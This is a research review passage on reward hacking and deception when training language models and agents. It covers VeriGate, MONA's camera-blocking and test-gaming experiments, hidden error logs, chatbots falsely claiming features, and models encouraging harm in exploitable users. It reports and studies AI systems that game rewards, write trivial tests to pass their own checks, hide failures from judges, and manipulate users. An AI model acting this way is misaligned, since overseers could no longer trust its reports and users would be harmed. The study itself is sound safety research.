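If a program can check the answer, a developer can limit step scores to cases where the check gives no guidance. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) starts from a training method that compares a group of solutions to the same problem. If every solution in the group is wrong, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the reward. At the start of training, this happened on 46% of the problems in one dataset for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and on 42% for one with 7 billion. VeriGate uses step scores only for these groups. When some solutions are right and others wrong, only the answer check counts.

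The percentages below are for school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH-500).

| Reward | Small model, GSM8K | Small model, MATH-500 | Larger model, GSM8K | Larger model, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 71.1 | 39.8 | 92.3 | 61.7 |
| Product of step scores | 31.2 | 14.2 | 92.0 | 61.0 |
| VeriGate | 72.1 | 41.6 | 92.3 | 62.3 |

Replacing the answer check with step scores badly hurt the small model but barely hurt the larger one. Most of the protection seems to come from the gate. When Agrawal and colleagues kept the product rule but used it only for groups with no right answer, the small model recovered to 71.0% and 39.6%. The step scores then added little on these two tests, and an improved version of answer-only training scored higher still on MATH-500, at 44.4%. VeriGate's gains were larger on some other tests.

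VeriGate credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, then compares this sum with the group's average. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a trick that raises every sum in the group by the same amount gains nothing. The proof does not cover padding a solution with extra steps, which gives it more scores to add up. The gate limits the harm by restricting these sums to problems the model cannot yet solve.

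Rewarding milestones is another compromise. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) train agents to operate a phone by tapping and typing. A language model reads a successful run and lists its key events, such as opening the search page. Later runs earn reward for reaching these milestones in order, as well as for completing the task. Like the reward machine for the boat race, the method tracks which milestone comes next, so an agent cannot earn reward for the same one repeatedly. In successful runs, only the steps that reach a milestone earn the extra reward, so an agent gains nothing by padding these runs with unnecessary steps.

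With the larger of two models, agents rewarded for reaching milestones completed 44.0% of tasks, compared with 39.7% when rewarded only for the outcome and 36.2% when a model scored each step. On hard tasks the figures were 19.0%, 9.5% and 14.3%. These would correspond to four, two and three successes in 21 tasks, so the difference could easily be luck. The study did not measure whether agents gamed the reward. It also recognised milestones by comparing a description of the agent's action with the text of the milestone, and an action that matched might not have had the intended effect.

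### Which is harder to game?

The survey by Zheng and colleagues rates outcome rewards as the most resistant to gaming because they depend on checking against a known answer. It rates step scores as more vulnerable, especially to wordiness. Its own measurement is weak evidence for this, because it shows only that step length varies more than solution length in one dataset, not that a model can use that variation to get more reward. The training experiments are better evidence, and for maths they mostly agree with the survey.

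But the protection comes from checking against a known answer, not from judging only the outcome. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the scorer that judged only the answer also gave full marks for appended problems. They tried another outcome reward that needs no known answers, which rewarded the model when its 16 solutions agreed with one another. After 150 updates, the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

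The opposite view, that judging steps makes a reward harder to game, is most convincing when an agent can get the right result without doing the work people care about. Examples are research that must be based on its sources, and the earlier case of a delivery that counts only if nobody blocked the camera. Even in these cases, the step reward needs a test the agent cannot pass just by writing the right words.

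For a maths problem or a program with reliable tests, the answer check should therefore come first, with step scores to help when every attempt fails. Long tasks with a clear end and recognisable stages suit an outcome check combined with milestones. Tasks whose outcome nobody can check, such as giving advice or making a long-term plan, are difficult. For these, developers have to rely on learned step scores, perhaps with a short optimisation horizon (see the next section), or on people's ratings of whole conversations (covered in a later section).

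In such cases, a second scorer that isn't used in training can reveal some of the gaming. Agrawal and colleagues tried this on problems that their models almost never solved. The model trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 from the scorer it had trained against and 0.03 from a different one. For VeriGate, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14. The second scorer made the exploit visible, but because both models were right less than 2% of the time, its scores could not show that either model's reasoning was sound.

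## Does it help to stop later rewards from shaping earlier actions?

VeriGate credited each step with its own score and the scores of later steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits actions with later rewards, so the coffee robot could learn to spend Monday making its owner crave coffee on Tuesday. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests a training method that removes this credit, called "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". The method credits each action only with its immediate reward and a judge's opinion, formed at the time, of how useful the action will be later.

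### From the whole run to a single step

At each step $i$, ordinary training favours the action $a_i$ with the highest value of

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big],$$

where $T$ is the last step and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ways the run might continue. Myopic optimisation shortens the optimisation horizon to one step, so only the immediate reward $r(s_i, a_i)$ counts.

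A coffee robot trained like this would have no reason to scheme, but it wouldn't learn to fetch coffee either. Walking to the machine earns nothing, and the reward for the delivery no longer reinforces it. MONA therefore adds a second term:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the judge's estimate of how much the action improves the robot's prospects. A judge who knows the robot needs coffee can approve of each step towards the machine. If the robot spends Monday telling its owner how tired they look, the rewards for Tuesday's deliveries do not reinforce that behaviour, and the judge has little reason to approve of it.

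The judge can look at everything that has happened so far, so the reward can still be history-dependent. But the approval must not depend on the action's consequences. In replies to readers of a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah allow a small exception for agents that operate a computer. The judge could see the immediate result of a click, which would catch simple mistakes.

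According to the post, MONA changes where the agent's foresight comes from. Ordinary training reinforces whatever led to high reward, whether or not anyone understands why it worked. Under MONA, foresight comes from the judge, so training reinforces only plans that make sense to the judge. To train a neural network this way, the researchers split each run into single steps, add the judge's approval to each step's reward, and apply the usual training update to those steps.

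### Which incentives disappear

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an earlier action sets up a later reward. Farquhar and colleagues require that at least two steps of an undesired strategy be necessary together for its high return, with neither sufficient alone. Creating a craving on Monday and satisfying it on Tuesday would count, but a chatbot flattering its user in a single reply would not.

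Their main theorem applies the path test for control incentives to the choice of one action, $a_i$. Under ordinary training, the causal diagram contains the path

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

for every later step $j$, with $s_i$ standing for the state that the action affects. The diagram therefore admits a control incentive over every later state and reward. Under MONA, the only utilities are $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$. Later states and rewards still exist, but no path leads from them to either utility, so the agent has no control incentive over them.

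The agent may still have a control incentive over the present state, the immediate reward and the approval. The researchers say that it can gain by making a bad action look good to the judge. The theorem's proof also no longer holds if the judge waits to see what happens before approving, because the diagram then needs an arrow from later states to the approval.

### Blocking the camera to score twice

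The researchers' simplest test is a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, based on a 2015 example by Stuart Armstrong. An agent on a four-by-four grid pushes boxes into a hole in the bottom left corner. It gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, and a run lasts at most 50 steps. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so a camera pointed along the bottom row ends the run when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the blocking box.

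To calculate the approval, the researchers trained an expert that puts only one box in the hole, then computed the reward this expert could expect from each position. Suppose the agent could either finish honestly in 5 steps or block the camera now and have both boxes in the hole after 15 steps, and that once the camera is blocked, the expert would need 7 more steps to put a box in.

| Next move | Return over the whole run | Immediate reward | Approval | Immediate reward plus approval |
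|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a box towards the hole | 0.95 | −0.01 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Push a box in front of the camera | 1.85 | −0.01 | At most 0.93 | At most 0.92 |

An agent that maximises its return over the whole run blocks the camera. The MONA agent doesn't, because the expert would put in only one box either way, and blocking the camera would just delay that. This doesn't require telling the expert that blocking the camera is wrong.

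The trained agents behaved accordingly. With a one-step horizon they put in one box, and with a long horizon they blocked the camera and put in both. In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and it stopped doing so after training with MONA. This is evidence that MONA does more than make the agent less likely to discover the trick. This agent was already using the trick, so it must have stopped because training no longer favoured it.

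### Easy tests for easy code

In a more realistic experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write tests for its own programs. For each of 649 training problems, it read a description of a short program and wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. It then wrote the program. This imitates cases where developers cannot fully check an agent's work and rely on the agent for part of the evaluation.

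Each step had its own reward:

- **Tests:** A fixed copy of the same model judged each test, giving 1 point if the input was valid and the expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 if neither did. The average was the main part of the reward, with small adjustments for the number of tests and their format. The instructions for scoring did not ask whether the tests covered the whole problem.
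- **Code:** The reward was the share of the model's own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. This reward had ten times the weight of the one for tests.

Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions. They think this instruction also subtly affected what the model tried and learned. They trained it ten times with each method.

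After 300 to 400 training updates, both agents were writing better programs, but their tests had begun to differ. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of every word in a text, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string. The MONA agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a blank space. Both sets of tests contained some wrong answers.

By about 500 updates, the ordinary agent was clearly hacking its reward. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program, `return A`, returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The MONA agent wrote the correct `return sorted(A)`, which is eight characters longer and so adds 0.016 to the length penalty. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same value.

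The ordinary agent scored higher on the rewards used in training, but the MONA agent did much better on separate, high-quality tests that neither agent had written. In another experiment, on loan decisions, ordinary training, unlike MONA, led to decisions that depended on a forbidden attribute, even though a monitor penalised any mention of it.

In both experiments, the two methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also reinforced the first. Rewarding each step was therefore not enough to prevent the hack. This matters for process reward models because developers often add up the models' step scores over a whole solution.

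In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) questioned why MONA worked in the test-writing experiment. A judge that scores only validity and correctness should give full marks to ten copies of an easy, correct test. MONA would then give the agent no reason to prefer better tests, and the result would depend on which tests the model happened to write first. Lindner, one of the researchers, replied that the judge probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions did not mention thoroughness. The researchers had not tried a judge that rewarded correctness alone.

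Lindner considers this bias realistic, since a human judge would also find ten identical tests odd. The same judge scored both agents, so its bias alone cannot explain the difference between them. But it may explain why the MONA agent's tests stayed good. MONA removes the extra reward for easy tests, but something else has to make good tests more attractive.

The researchers also report a failed experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but ended up bidding competitively under both ordinary training and MONA, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

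### How far ahead, and how good a judge?

Designers can choose a horizon between one step and the whole run. With a horizon of $M$ steps, training counts the rewards of the next $M$ steps and ignores any later ones. Discounting, by contrast, never cuts off distant rewards completely.

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers tried horizons from 1 to 50. As the horizon grew, agents began to block the camera, first from starting positions where this took few steps and eventually from every position. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes, a longer horizon was safe. In practice, a designer could not rely on picking a safe horizon, because that requires knowing how many steps the shortest hack would take.

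The researchers then added random errors to the judge's approval. With a one-step horizon, a very unreliable judge produced agents that often failed to put in any box. A longer horizon made up for the judge's mistakes because the agent could learn more from the reward itself, but only until the horizon was long enough to make blocking the camera worthwhile. Lindner told Filan that with noisy approval, horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still produced the intended behaviour. This range narrowed as the judge got worse, because the agent needed a longer horizon to be competent while the hack still took the same number of steps.

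Without any approval, agents also needed a longer horizon to do the task, but they hacked less than agents with a very noisy judge.

Lindner acknowledged that random errors are a mild test, because they are unlikely to favour the particular sequence of moves that a hack needs. A judge with a consistent bias might favour that sequence. He expects that most such biases would not reward preparations for a hack, but regards this as an open question.

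It is also not always true that a longer horizon leads to more reward. Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample in which the agent chooses between two paths:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent with a one-step horizon takes the upper path because it gives a reward of 1, while the lower path gives −1. With a two-step horizon, the totals are −9 for the upper path and 9 for the lower, so the agent takes the lower path, which is disastrous. With a three-step horizon, it takes the upper path again. Similarly, a short-sighted agent can begin a long hack by accident if the preparation earns a high reward of its own. The researchers think this is unlikely in the real world, but the possibility prevents them from proving that a short horizon rules out hacks above a certain length.

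### When the judge looks at the result

Basing approval on evidence instead of a guess did not solve the problem in the loan task. After the agent's first step, a frozen copy of the model, one that no longer learned, finished the task, and the outcome of its decision served as the approval for that step. The agent soon learned to write its first step to sway the frozen copy, and decisions again came to depend on the forbidden attribute. The agent could no longer coordinate with its future self, but it could exploit the frozen copy because the copy's reactions were predictable.

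A theorem in the paper points to the same problem. If the approval equals the reward that an optimal policy would go on to collect, the one-step agent learns a policy that is optimal for the whole run. The researchers present this as evidence that MONA can be competitive. But if the reward is wrong, the optimal policy includes the hack. In Camera Dropbox, a judge who could perfectly foresee the points would approve of blocking the camera.

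Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of forming approval by how much they depend on outcomes. Near the safe end, the judge predicts how useful an action will be without seeing what the agent does next. The other end is running the whole task and rewarding actions by the result, which is the same as ordinary training. A prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, is in between. Traders might notice that a hidden trick will earn a high score and bet on it, which would raise the approval even if the judge doesn't know why.

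The same problem can arise when a person judges an action by imagining its result. Filan describes a 2020 argument by Richard Ngo about an AI writing a book. The judge reads the first paragraph and approves it because they imagine liking the finished book. But they might like the book only because it is effective propaganda. In that case, the approval rewards the AI for starting on a plan to manipulate the judge, even though training optimizes only one step ahead.

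Filan suggests that the danger is greatest when a judge correctly expects a good result but does not see the bad way in which the agent will get it. A judge who does not foresee that a hack will succeed has no reason to approve of preparing it, and a judge who sees how it would succeed will reject it.

Lindner agreed but thought this case unlikely for a human judge. Filan's counterexample was an agent that sets up a company or another program to pursue a target. The judge can be confident that it will hit the target without knowing how. Lindner replied that such a judge has in effect brought the outcome reward forward into the approval, and that the researchers have no general method for avoiding this. Since people delegate work in this way all the time, judges with partial understanding may not be as rare as he expects. (The next section discusses whether showing people the outcome makes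 their judgements better or worse.)

### A reproduction with a learned judge

The researchers used a correct reward function to create the expert in Camera Dropbox, but a designer who needed MONA would not have one. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced this expert with a judge that learned from examples. The judge used two simple statistical models, one to estimate the probability that a move would lead to the intended behaviour and the other to estimate the probability that it would lead to a hack. Its approval was the first probability minus the second.

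| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval, original data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned judge | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures in the first two rows come from data that the original researchers released. Heath checked these data but did not repeat the full training, so the figures confirm the first experiment's findings but are not an independent replication.

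The agent in the bottom row failed in about 88% of runs, so the row is weak evidence of safety. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole has little opportunity to block a camera first. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, about 31 runs of the maximum length, while the original experiments used about a million steps. With more training, it might have learned the task, the hack or both.

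Heath acknowledges this and notes that most results come from one training run per setting. The learned judge may also have been too crude to teach the agent anything. These pilots therefore leave open whether MONA can work with a judge that someone could build for a new task.

### What would MONA cost?

A MONA agent will not learn strategies that work for reasons its judge cannot see. The standard example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match in which the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

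They argue that an agent could still become better than its judge. If approval equals the reward an expert could expect to collect from then on, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every position. People can also recognise good ideas they would not have had themselves. Lindner's example is a supervisor who reads a student's research proposal and immediately sees that it is excellent.

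Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks even Move 37 may be less extreme than it seems. Commentators found it strange but did not dismiss it. Programs have since discovered surprising opening moves, some of which begin to make sense to people who look about ten moves ahead, in a game of around 200. Filan proposed training a Go program with approval from a model that plays like a good amateur, to see how far the program could surpass it. That would measure how much performance is lost by using MONA in a game where the score is reliable.

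Much research on training agents tries to do the opposite and credit earlier actions for later rewards. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the scarcity of rewards before the end of a task as a fundamental bottleneck, and presents a method for identifying which earlier decisions deserve credit for the final result. *One Act, Many Masks* (2026) describes several other attempts to solve this problem. These methods try to use information that MONA is designed to discard.

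A reader of the blog post asked why companies had not adopted MONA if it worked. One of the researchers answered that MONA often lowers the measured reward, and that there was not yet much serious reward hacking to justify that loss. The paper likewise advised against using it for the systems of early 2025, except perhaps where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that exploits have since become more complex and involve more steps, which strengthens the case for accepting some loss of performance. But MONA's tests with language models had only two steps, so they provide little evidence of how large that loss would be for an agent that works for hours.

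### Hacks in one step, and goals the model already has

MONA does nothing to prevent hacks that take only one step. In the test-writing experiment, some agents wrote programs that listed every test input with its expected answer. The penalty for long code removed the incentive to do this, but MONA itself did not discourage it. MONA also would not discourage a chatbot from flattering its user in a single reply.

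Farquhar and colleagues reply that a single step gives an agent fewer ways to mislead its judge and less time to reach situations that nobody understands. They expect a hack of this kind to produce useless behaviour more often than dangerous behaviour. This depends on what counts as a step. Lindner suggests choosing the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up something irreversible, for example by judging it after an hour of work instead of a day. A more capable agent can do more in an hour, and the right length for a strongly superhuman system is uncertain, according to the paper.

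The remaining objection is that a language model may already have picked up goals from human text before reinforcement learning begins. It could then act now to commit its later selves to those goals, even though MONA gives it no reward for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a reasonable concern but not an inevitable outcome, and they offer no guarantee against it. MONA could train the camera-blocking agent to stop blocking the camera because the judge scored those moves lower. If a model's preparations look as useful to the judge as honest work, they get the same approval, so training doesn't discourage them.

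## Do agents learn to deceive people who judge whole trajectories?

MONA's judge must rate an action before seeing its outcome. More commonly, people compare completed trajectories, and training rewards each trajectory as a whole. This gives the judges more information, but they rarely see everything the agent did. Someone who asks an assistant to install software may see a log of messages at the end, but not what happened on the machine.

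### Rewarding what the judge believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what this kind of training rewards. Standard methods assume that a person who compares trajectories $\vec{s}$ and $\vec{s}'$ prefers $\vec{s}$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s}'))}},$$

where $G$ is the true return and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better one. If people see everything, enough comparisons reveal $G$ up to an added constant, which makes no difference to which policy is best.

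Now suppose the person sees only the log, $\vec{O}(\vec{s})$. They form a belief $B$ about which trajectory produced it and judge by the return they expect. A training method that ignores this learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}'} B\big(\vec{s}' \mid \vec{O}(\vec{s})\big)\, G(\vec{s}').$$

All trajectories that produce the same log get the same reward, so the agent gains by producing logs that suggest good work.

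Lang and colleagues describe two failures, deceptive inflation and overjustification. A judge overestimates a trajectory if $G_{\text{obs}}$ is higher than $G$, and underestimates it if $G_{\text{obs}}$ is lower. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the judge than the truly best policy does and leads to more overestimation on average. It shows overjustification if it leads to less underestimation than the best policy but has a lower true return. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work. The supervisor is better informed, but the two have no time left to plan what to do next.

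They prove that if no truly best policy looks best, an agent following the policy that does look best must show at least one of these two faults. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

### An error message that disappears

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics card for calculations. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, installing CUDA adds another 10, and a failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5. The agent can also add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If this hides a failure, the reward falls by a further $r$, because the user dislikes not being told.

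If a hidden attempt fails, the log shows only that the drivers are installed, exactly as if the agent had stopped there. Let $p_H$ be the probability that the judge, seeing this log, assigns to a hidden failure. The judge then values the log at

$$(1 - p_H)\cdot 1 + p_H\,(1 - 5 - r) = 1 - p_H(5 + r).$$

A failure that appears in the log is worth $1 - 5 = -4$. Hiding errors therefore looks better than showing them whenever

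$$p_H < \frac{5}{5 + r}.$$

At $r = 1$, the agent earns more by being open about a failure than by hiding it only if the judge would be more than 83% sure that the agent hid it. At $r = 5$, the threshold is 50%.

The table gives the average returns for two cases with $r = 1$. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and $p_H$ is 0.5. In the second, it installs successfully only 10% of the time and the judge is very suspicious, with $p_H$ at 0.9.

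| After installing the drivers | True return, first case | Return the judge sees, first case | True return, second case | Return the judge sees, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent learns to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. In the second, it should stop, because installing CUDA will probably fail. But the suspicious judge takes a log that mentions only drivers as a sign of a cover-up, so the agent learns overjustification, which here means attempting the installation anyway and leaving the output visible to show that it has nothing to hide.

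Making the judge more suspicious cannot fix the second case. If the chance that CUDA works is above zero but below one in three, stopping never looks best, whatever the judge believes, because a hidden attempt produces the same log as stopping if it fails and a visible success if it works.

Success can also be hard for the judge to see. In another example, the agent can install NumPy, a mathematics package, with a default setting that logs only errors. An empty log could then mean that the installation worked or that the agent skipped it. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and a long log lowers the reward the judge gives by 1. If the judge thinks the chance that an empty log means success is above 30%, the agent skips the installation and still gets credit for it. Below 30%, it installs NumPy with the long log. Either way, it doesn't learn to install NumPy with the default setting,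 which is what the user would like.

Lang and colleagues trained small agents on both examples, using a simulated judge. The CUDA agents switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the formula predicts, and the NumPy agents matched the prediction in all but four settings. These results confirm the calculation, but they don't show how suspicious real people are.

One remedy is to account for the judge's beliefs in the training method. In four test cases where standard training failed, this produced the best policy three times, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so comparisons can't reveal how much the judge would mind the difference, however many are collected. The method also requires knowing what each judge would believe after each log, which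 the researchers could specify because they used a simulation.

### Rating a purchase before and after the outcome

In the model above, the log depends only on what happened, so the agent cannot describe its own work. A chatbot can describe its work and also shape what people expect to happen next. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this is a problem whenever people rate advice before acting on it. The ratings then depend on people's predictions of how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot can raise its ratings by making those predictions too optimistic.

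Their alternative is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After each conversation, a language model simulates the customer's decision and its outcome, and the judge sees the simulation before giving feedback. The facts about the outcome must not depend on what the chatbot said. If a television is only 4K, telling the customer it is 8K doesn't change what they find when they unpack it.

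The researchers trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise customers on products, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the chatbot could see the features of three options, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the judge, and also simulated the outcomes. For each task, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations.

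They also calculated the true benefit to the customer. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying something suitable scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,500 when $1,000 would have been enough scores 0.67.

With immediate feedback, ratings rose during training while the true benefit fell. For product advice from Llama-2-7B, the average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true benefit was −0.71. With hindsight, the rating was 0.41 and the benefit was 0.18. In one example, a customer wanted an 8K television, but none of the three televisions was 8K. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said two of them were 8K, while the one trained with hindsight said none was.

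Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, giving each person a shopping requirement. Participants chose questions, read prepared answers from one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
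|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, people liked both chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. This is the most worrying result for anyone who collects ratings at the end of a chat.

Hindsight works well in this setting because the outcome reveals the fact the chatbot might have lied about. For advice with slower effects, the judge would need to see further ahead. The researchers prove a bound on the error from cutting off the future, which shrinks as the simulation gets longer. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 with no hindsight and about 0.13 after 40 steps. The bound assumes that the judge can evaluate the outcomes they see, and the researchers acknowledge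 that a simple simulation may miss the consequences of complicated, multi-stage decisions.

### Would hindsight also reward a scheme?

Farquhar and colleagues give almost the opposite advice, because a judge who waits for the result also rewards any scheme that produced it. Two of the earlier examples show how timing can matter:

| Behaviour | Judged at once | Judged after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
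| A chatbot says a 4K television is 8K | High rating | Low rating |
| A robot spends Monday making its owner crave Tuesday's coffee | Low rating | High rating |

An owner who enjoyed Tuesday's coffee may be satisfied with the robot, just as Bob was satisfied once the AI had converted him to conspiracy theories. People can correct a mistaken prediction in hindsight, but hindsight doesn't help if the agent has changed the outcome or the person who judges it.

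The experiments are consistent with each other, since each method worked against the problem its designers had built into the test. In the shopping task, the chatbot could influence what customers bought but not the features of the products, and the conversations were too short for much scheming. In Camera Dropbox, the agent could raise its score by scheming.

MONA's loan experiment, where the agent learned to sway the frozen copy that finished its task, comes closest to a real conflict. In hindsight simulation, the agent's reward also depends on how a fixed language model, playing the customer, responds to its words. A chatbot could learn phrases that work only on this simulated customer. Real customers in the human study benefited too, which is evidence that the chatbot did not mainly learn such phrases. But the study didn't look for exploits that appear only with more training.

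A task could also contain both problems. An AI that manages someone's savings might exaggerate a fund's prospects today and, months later, alter the account statement its client uses to judge the result. Immediate ratings would reward the exaggeration, and ratings made in hindsight would reward the altered statement. Neither group tested a task like this. The survey *AI Deception* counts delayed reward hacking among the deceptive strategies that unfold over longer periods. It recommends process-based supervision, which is closer to MONA's position.

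Companies face a similar choice about which feedback to use. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) describes a streaming service that can measure clicks immediately, return visits weekly and subscription renewals monthly. Training on clicks can fill the service with clickbait, but renewals are too rare to train a whole system on. The paper's method uses the plentiful short-term data to learn a family of policies, then uses the long-term data to choose among them, for example by deciding how strongly to favour varied content. This could also limit scheming, because the long-term reward adjusts a few broad settings and doesn't reinforce individual recommendations. But a service can also raise renewals by making itself hard to give up, so a longer-term measure doesn't necessarily reflect what is good for the user.

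### Thumbs up from susceptible users

In the best-known experiment on models manipulating the people who give them feedback, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The conversations were about personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics, and the model wrote only one or two replies in each.

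The booking task resembles the software installation. The booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see, and users tend to give bad ratings when they hear about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. When the researchers used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying but more often steered users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

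In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers varied how many users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged things like drug use, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely changed. A good average across all users can therefore hide serious harm to a few. The experiment does not show how common exploitable users are, because the users were simulated and the researchers designed some of them to be easy to exploit.

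Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps, expecting more manipulation. They found no significant increase compared with one or two steps, but training was unstable. They concluded that their method did not optimise well enough over long conversations, so the result is weak evidence that longer horizons are safe.

### Training over many turns

Later work has trained or optimised models over longer conversations. *EvoEmo* (2025) found that seller agents developed manipulative and deceptive tactics in price negotiations between language models. It attributes this to a capable model, a single self-interested goal and a conversation long enough to build up a false story and wear down a buyer's resistance. Since all three were present together, it is unclear how much the length of the conversation contributed. The paper recommends penalties for unethical tactics and checks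 that cover the entire dialogue.

A reward for the whole conversation can also include such a penalty. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure how far a conversation moves a listener away from the truth. If $\phi$ lists the true facts as ones and zeros, $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the listener's beliefs before and after the speaker's $n$ messages, and the bars add up the differences over all the facts, the measure is

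$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert\Big).$$

Suppose a house is small and has no garage, and a buyer first gives "spacious" and "has a garage" a probability of 0.5 each, for a total error of 1. After four messages from the seller, the buyer gives "spacious" 0.9 and is still unsure about the garage, so the error is 1.4 and the measure is 0.1. The seller may have used only hints that are literally true, in which case a count of false statements would miss the deception. This measure agreed with 20 people's ratings of deception better than four other measures did, with a correlation of 0.79.

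The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B to persuade buyers to view a house, and calculated the reward at the end of each conversation. They rescaled the measure to run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Success at the task | Misleading effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained on task success (KTO) | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained on the deception penalty (KTO) | 0.39 | 0.28 |
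| Trained on the deception penalty (PPO) | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Trained to imitate selected conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |

Abdulhai and colleagues found that rewarding a model for success over the whole conversation hardly changed how misleading it was. This is weak evidence about the incentive to deceive, because the model also got worse at its task. When they added a penalty for deception and trained with the PPO algorithm, the misleading effect was 78% lower than for the instruction-tuned model. They report no significant loss of performance, although average success was lower than before training. Training the model to imitate selected conversations avoided that loss but reduced deception less.

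The penalty requires both a judge that knows the true facts and a second language model that estimates what the listener believes. This is feasible when the conversation is about a fictional house. In the software example, a judge with the same knowledge would have seen the hidden error, and the problem would not have arisen.

In October, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* on a model they trained as a mental health counsellor, using a reward model that imitates the preferences of clinical psychologists. When they trained the counsellor on single replies, its reward kept rising, but its score on a separate counselling test peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start.

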